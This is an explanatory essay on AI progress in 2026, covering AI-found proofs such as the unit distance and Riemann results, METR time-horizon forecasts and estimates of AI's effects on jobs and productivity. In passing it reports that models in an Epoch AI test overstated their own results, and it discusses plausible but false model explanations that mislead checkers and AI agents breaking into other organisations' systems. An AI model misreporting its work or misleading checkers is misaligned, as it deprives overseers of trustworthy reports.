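In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more pairs, because each point can have neighbours one unit away in more directions. With a spacing of 1/5, most points have 12 such neighbours, since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², and the grid has about 6n pairs.

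The Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i² = −1, show how to find more directions. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both results lie at distance √65 from zero, because 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of directions but makes the grid finer, so it takes more points to span one unit. The best balance gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The C/log log n term shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

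The model's proof, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, shows that for infinitely many values of n some arrangement has at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. With so small a δ, the new arrangements are only sure to beat the grid when n is astronomically large, but they do beat it eventually, so the conjecture is false. The best upper limit that anyone has proved grows as n^(4/3), so the true rate is still unknown.

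The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and therefore more differences of length one. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to points in a plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result has taught mathematicians something new.

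The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software for searching through proof strategies, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The result is therefore clearer evidence about a model than most results are, because no harness contributed to it. The evidence about how the model found the proof is much weaker. OpenAI released the proof and what it calls an abridged chain of thought, the rewritten summary that Quanta Magazine described. Anyone can check the proof, but people outside the company can't see how many false starts came before it or what led the model to number theory. A summary by people who already know the answer is also likely to look more orderly than the search did.

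### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

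In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, asked by a staff member to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". In November Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis.

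Alpöge's announcement, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who did what. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a determinant argument, to 16 November. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

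He gives one example. The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem. That argument uses functions that vanish several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

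The proof is joint work, and it used an idea from a rival company's model. It shows that Claude can supply decisive steps in a very hard argument once an expert has chosen the direction, but not that Claude would have chosen the same direction alone. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several Lean checkers. Those checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't show which of the two collaborators had which idea.

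### A longer list of results

A company can choose which successes to publicise, so a few famous cases might give a misleading picture. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reduced this problem by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, some by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance.

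Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures count against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples. One number is enough to refute a claim about all numbers, and a computer can try a great many, whereas a proof needs an argument that covers every case. But some counterexamples take more than trying cases. The unit distance proof is one, and it took deep theory to show that the arrangements exist.

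The figures for OpenAI's October release are similar. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. (Williams puts the release at 706 results.) About 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples. The model therefore made publishable progress on only about one problem in ten. That is less than the headlines suggest, but few mathematicians could do as well.

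Only ten of these proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much help a model had, which has already caused trouble. Scientific American reported that when OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September, rumours were circulating among mathematicians about where the proof had come from, and that the company denied all allegations.

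### Known tricks and wide searches

An unpublished proof can consist of published parts. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in another. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

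This is recombination, as one would expect from Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" hypothesis, but the hypothesis explains it only if "retrieval" is defined broadly. Nothing in the literature linked Sauer's trick to those problems, so the model had to select it from thousands of others and adapt it. If that counts as retrieval, so does much of what mathematicians call having an idea. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it came with a prediction, for example that models should fail on problems that need a technique with no close precedent. Once somebody solves some of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model didn't, the solutions could help test that prediction.

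Perhaps the model tries so many combinations that one of them works. Suppose a proof requires 30 choices in a row, each with ten plausible options, which makes 10^30 combinations. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 20 million tokens pay for 2,000 attempts. If the model makes each choice correctly with probability q, it can expect one success when

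2,000 × q^30 = 1

which gives q ≈ 0.78. Picking options at random would give q = 0.1. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the search helps only a model that already chooses well.

A perfect guide that confirmed each correct choice would cut the search to at most 30 × 10 = 300 tries. Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, and most valid steps lead nowhere. It does catch mistakes early, and Google DeepMind has built an agent that uses it this way. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that the agent solved nine open Erdős problems. It had 353 to try, all of which people had already translated into Lean, according to *Who verifies the verifier?*. The unit distance problem was not among them, and Lean's library had little of the theory needed to prove the result. The general-purpose model had no checker to rely on for that problem,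 so it must have avoided or caught its own mistakes.

AlphaEvolve depends on its surroundings even more, because scoring software selects which of its programs to keep. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao tried it on 67 problems in 2025. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the study, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The achievement was the breadth of the results, which owes a lot to how easily the system can repeat its attempts. He also found that the system seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", which would make no difference to a system that simply applied a method. He doesn't know why it seemed to help.

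### Research without a proof checker

Two tests from 2026 used a different kind of new problem, from AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

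Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

If a general ability to reason explained the mathematical results, one might expect more of it to carry over to experimental research. Training is one likely reason that more didn't. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers suits mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong. An experiment gives noisy results, and somebody has to judge how much they show. The overstated write-ups show poor judgement of this kind, which counts against these models under any definition of reasoning that includes weighing evidence.

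The comparison is also harsh because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Many other people presumably looked for improvements at the same time and found nothing as good, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The two studies cover only three research tasks between them, and they tested models that their makers have since replaced. They show that ability is uneven across fields, but not that the proofs came from retrieval.

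### Holding people to the same standard

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems harms the field. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates their concern. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of it, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

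The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By that definition, a text can become a proof after the model has finished writing it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Their work didn't change how the model found the proof, so whether people understand a proof is a separate question from whether a model reasoned its way to it.

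If a sceptic demanded more than a correct new proof before crediting a model with reasoning, most of the obvious requirements would disqualify people too. Hardly any human theorem is made entirely of new ingredients. In an interview that Williams quotes, Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, and the unit distance proof made such a connection. Requiring every step to be valid would favour the machines. De Toffoli and Duede point out that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, acknowledges that it still has problems.

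A fairer demand is that whoever finds a proof should be able to tell which assumptions it needs, adapt it to a related problem and recognise where it would fail, as a mathematician usually can. Researchers could ask a model to do this with its own proofs. They could also change an assumption so that the argument fails and see whether the model notices.

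## Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

A new proof shows what one model could do at the time. People mostly forecast what later models will do in one of two ways. Some measure performance over several years and extend the trend, which requires no opinion on whether models reason. Others argue from how models work, for instance that models which piece together learned examples will keep failing on problems those examples don't cover.

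### Time horizons

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

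P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that is a factor of

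2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on the older tasks in March 2025. If the trend continued, they would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. A year later they would reach 2,700 hours, more than most people work in a year.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The estimated rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate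 of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Some doublings of the AI time horizon represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models have since moved beyond the two-to-30-minute range, so this mostly affects the older part of the trend.

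### How often a longer task fails

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, measured in human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

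P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task it completes with probability s is then

t = h × log₂(1/s)

For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives 27 × 0.322 ≈ 8.7 hours at 80% success and 27 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.39 hours, or 23 minutes, at 99%.

The estimates for GPT-5 were already some way from this model. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, but a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

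P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. The difference is large for a model with a 27-hour horizon:

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
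| Chance of completing a 100-hour task | 8% | 22% |

Even these figures depend on the choice of curve. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

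Self-correction is one reason why failures might not accumulate at a constant rate. A mistake ruins a task only if the agent fails to notice and repair it. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake every four hours on average. If every mistake is fatal, its half-life is

4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.8 hours

If an agent repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one in ten is fatal and its half-life rises to 28 hours. Repairing 95% raises it to 55 hours. An agent can therefore double its half-life without making fewer mistakes, by leaving 5% of them unrepaired instead of 10%. For the same reason, multiplying the success rates of single steps, as Khan and colleagues did for the Tower of Hanoi, can badly underestimate a model that checks its work. Debugging suits such a model because a crash reveals the mistake, whereas a flawed research plan may show no sign of trouble for months.

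A falling failure rate doesn't prove that an agent corrects itself, though, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent never corrects itself and has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 100 hours on the easy half. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62% of two-hour tasks, 52% of four-hour tasks and 47% of eight-hour tasks. The decline slows because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four hours, so lengthening them further makes little difference.

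Real results look like a mixture. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual kinds of horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely anyone measures the curves. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

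### Forecasts from trends

Some optimistic forecasts came true late. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours, and a model passed eight hours about six months later. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, was also too optimistic about 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85% by the end of August. The actual best score was about 75%. Another commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by the end of the year, and none did.

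Forecasts for 2026 have done better. On 14 January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from a new set of tasks and so is not a strict test of her forecast. Extending the trend seems to have worked better than revising it in response to one uncertain result.

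Using a trend to predict the date of a larger change requires more assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's next update moved the dates only slightly earlier. The original version of the group's model relied on METR's horizons, so the forecasters had to judge how long a horizon would be enough to replace the engineers, because that threshold can't be derived from the trend.

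In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

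### Forecasts from mechanism

Marcus made the best-known forecast based on how the models work in June 2025, days after Apple published its puzzle study. He had argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that if models such as Claude and o3 could not solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed "truly remote". He expected language models to remain useful for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing.

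There is no agreed test for AGI, so nobody can say that this forecast has failed. Marcus was right that the models of 2025 had a weakness, but their trouble with the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi was a poor guide to whether their successors could do much harder things. Within two months, models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad, and in 2026 they helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

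His warning about reliability has held up better. He wrote that nobody could simply drop o3 or Claude into a complex problem and expect it to work reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

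Many researchers shared Marcus's doubts about AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This forecast is also hard to score, because the survey came only months after the first reasoning models. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean training ever larger networks to predict text could attribute later progress to something else, but one who included reinforcement learning could not.

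ARC Prize predicted more specifically that AI systems would need more actions than people to complete the ARC-AGI-3 games, because they would have to explore more. This prediction failed within months. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting and with OpenAI's context management, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median successful player. ARC Prize still thinks that brute-force methods need extra exploration, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's rules. ARC Prize had wrongly assumed that models would search rather than work out the rules.

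On checkable tasks, forecasts that extended past trends have been more accurate than arguments based on how models work, though they were sometimes months too early or too late. The arguments went wrong when they treated a weakness of existing models as a limit on later ones, which had more training, better memory and better tools. Such arguments are still useful where there is no trend to extend or where the trend comes from a different kind of work.

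### Beyond the tested range

Extending the trend to 270 hours assumes that a task of several weeks is like a task of one day, only longer. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. The models carried out a series of steps that a program could check, and some versions had twice as many steps. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. Longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop for one model and about half for the other, so the amount of material to keep track of mattered at least as much as the number of steps.

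If leading models behave like Zhao's, they will succeed less often on tasks that take several weeks than a curve fitted to shorter tasks predicts. METR could test this by giving agents a short and a long version of the same software project and scoring both at the same early checkpoint. A model that had fully learned the procedure would do the shared steps equally well in both versions, so equal scores would support extending the trend. A lower score on the long version that persisted across generations of models would support the sceptics.

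### From checkable to uncheckable work

If recent progress came from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, progress should be slower where no program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which uses a setup that recent training has not focused on, but there was too little early data to be sure.

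METR's November report included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the question is how far performance on these tasks will lag behind performance on tasks that can be checked.

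In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the lag is already enormous. He compared data on how agents perform in real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, he estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with an "intern" that can do tasks of a few days, unless the intern often fails.

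Part of the gap may come from the tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some of the jobs people give to agents are impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall:

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

With a constant failure rate, an agent's 94% horizon is about a quarter of its 80% horizon, and with k = 0.6 it is about a ninth. If more than 20% of the jobs were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam also had to convert an index of benchmark scores into horizons, which adds uncertainty. Despite these problems, the gap is probably real, because METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

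METR's evaluation-design task offers a way to tell the two views apart. Researchers would judge designs without knowing which came from a model. If the share of the model's designs they find useful rises from near zero about as fast as coding horizons grow, then ability is carrying over from checkable work. If that share stays near zero while coding horizons double several more times, the sceptics are right about what the training teaches. The test would work only if companies had not trained their models on evaluations graded by experts, because that training could also explain an improvement.

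### Learning on the job

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows why the code looks the way it does and which past changes went badly. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can keep such knowledge only in its context or in notes. A sceptic would expect this to limit models in most jobs, however well they do on self-contained tasks.

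The ARC-AGI-3 games show that models can learn a lot this way in a short time. In one setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. But a game has fixed rules and ends quickly, while an employee has to spend months learning things that nobody has written down and that sometimes change.

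To test for this kind of learning, a company could give a model 50 related jobs in the same unfamiliar code over several months and let it keep notes. A second copy would do the same jobs without notes, to show how much of any improvement came from the later jobs being easier. If the first copy's advantage kept growing, as an employee's would, fixed parameters would matter less than sceptics think. If the advantage levelled off after the first few jobs, long horizons on self-contained tasks would be a poor guide to how models will do in jobs that depend on experience.

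## Effects on jobs and wages

An employer deciding whether to give a task to a model needs to know what the work will cost, including the cost of mistakes. AI is the cheaper choice if

AI cost + checking cost + (error rate × loss per error) < cost of a worker

Here the error rate is the share of tasks in which a mistake gets past the checker. Suppose a task costs $50 by hand, AI costs $2, checking costs $10 and a missed error costs $400. At an error rate of 5%, using AI costs

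2 + 10 + 0.05 × 400 = $32

At a 12% error rate, using AI costs $60, which is more than the worker costs. The two cost the same at 9.5%. But workers also make mistakes. If 3% of their tasks contain a missed error, doing the work by hand costs $62 once those errors are counted, so AI is slightly cheaper even at 12%.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model reasons, and it doesn't show how many jobs will disappear. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for labour. In the example, people used to do $50 worth of work on each task and now do $10 worth of checking. Customers would have to buy five times as many tasks to keep the total amount of work the same.

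### When the model's method affects the cost

The employer knows the 5% figure only from past tasks. Suppose a fifth of next year's tasks are of a new kind, and 40% of the model's answers to those contain a missed error. The overall rate is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

A general method would probably carry over to the new tasks, while a shortcut might not. The employer can also find out by checking a sample of the new work more thoroughly, with no theory of how the model works. But each new task costs 2 + 10 + 0.4 × 400 = $172 with AI, so an employer who gives the model 200 of them before noticing the problem loses

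200 × (172 − 50) = $24,400

Reliable knowledge of the model's method could have prevented that loss.

The method also affects whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms each give the same model one task, and each result has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, between about 36 and 64 firms will usually get a bad result. If the firms all ask much the same question and the model has one flawed way of answering it, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 get a bad result at once, which is more clients than a human accountant's misconception usually affects. The average loss is the same either way, so a single employer's comparison doesn't change, but an insurer or a regulator would care a great deal about the difference.

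A model's explanations can affect how many of its mistakes a checker catches. Suppose 10% of the model's raw answers are wrong. A checker who catches half of the mistakes leaves 5%, and the total cost is $32. If plausible but false explanations reassure the checker and only a fifth of the mistakes are caught, 8% remain and the cost rises to $44. This risk is realistic because a chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer. It matters less where a checker can test the result directly, for example by running a program.

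### Tests on paid work

Two tests from autumn 2025 tried to measure how well AI does paid work. For OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals in 44 occupations created tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. According to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), AI matched or beat professionals nearly half of the time.

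The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would have accepted.

The kind of work probably explains more of this gap than the length of the tasks, which explains little because a typical task took people several hours in both tests. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary background and mostly required documents, spreadsheets or slides, whereas many freelance projects required video, sound or 3D models. The standards also differed. A report can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to use, and the employer's comparison depends on the share of results that are unusable.

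Both scores predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how much results depend on the choice of tasks than of what AI can do now. When Epoch AI more recently tested models on its own daily work, none met the standard it expects of employees. All three tests measure performance and provide no evidence about how the models produced their work.

### Acemoglu's forecast and its critics

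Economists make a similar comparison for the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, published the best-known version that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital:

gain = exposed share × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

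The exposed share is the part of the economy made up of tasks that AI could affect, and the labour share is the part of those tasks' value that goes to workers. Acemoglu's inputs give

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got ten times as much. In 2026 Anton Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios based on a similar one. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the figures side by side.

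| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

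Korinek and colleagues state the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so 0.45 means that costs fall by about 36%.

Two of these inputs depend on how often AI makes mistakes, though none is a measure of reasoning. In the $50 example, the saving is 27% at an error rate of about 6%, and 40% at an error rate of 4.5%. A small difference in reliability can also determine whether a task is worth automating.

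Acemoglu then lowered his estimate because of an assumption about how AI learns. The experiments behind his 27% figure mostly involved what he called easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Verifying the identity of someone locked out of an account is an example. In hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right action depends on the context and there is no simple measure of success to learn from. If a quarter of the tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain becomes

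0.66% × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) ≈ 0.54%

That is close to the 0.55% estimate for the next decade in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The distinction between easy and hard tasks fit the later success of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it was a poor guide to which tasks would be easy for models. Research mathematicians have no simple rule for choosing the next step of a proof, yet models learned to find new proofs, perhaps because a finished proof can be checked.

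In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. He told Lichtenberg that AI was not yet good at hard tasks, and that very large productivity gains would need "something close to AGI". He also complained that models can't make unexpected connections between fields. This claim was already hard to defend, because OpenAI's model had made such a connection a month earlier in its unit distance proof. His doubts about messy, high-stakes work have more support.

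In July Acemoglu signed a statement by more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who had found many of Acemoglu's projections puzzling, helped to organise the statement. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption.

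In an October exchange reproduced in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence". His fellow economist Joshua Gans quotes him comparing it to "a brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. If he is right, error rates measured on today's tasks will understate those on future tasks. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people can learn to manage its faults as they manage one another's. He also objects to confining AI to safe uses, because that would leave experiments to a few people. Gans reads Acemoglu as worried about AI agents that break into other organisations' systems. The behaviour of such agents is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

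Other critics question Acemoglu's estimate of the savings from AI more than his view of which tasks it can affect. According to *AI Economics* (2026), his forecast and one that Anthropic made in January 2026 both cover just under a fifth of the wage bill. But Acemoglu used experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic used conversations with Claude from late 2025 which implied that it made people 9 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the speeds may not apply to the rest of their work.

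### Employment of young workers

The best data on actual employment come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, and tracked the same firms throughout so that changes in ADP's customers would not affect the results. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do.

They found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

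1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

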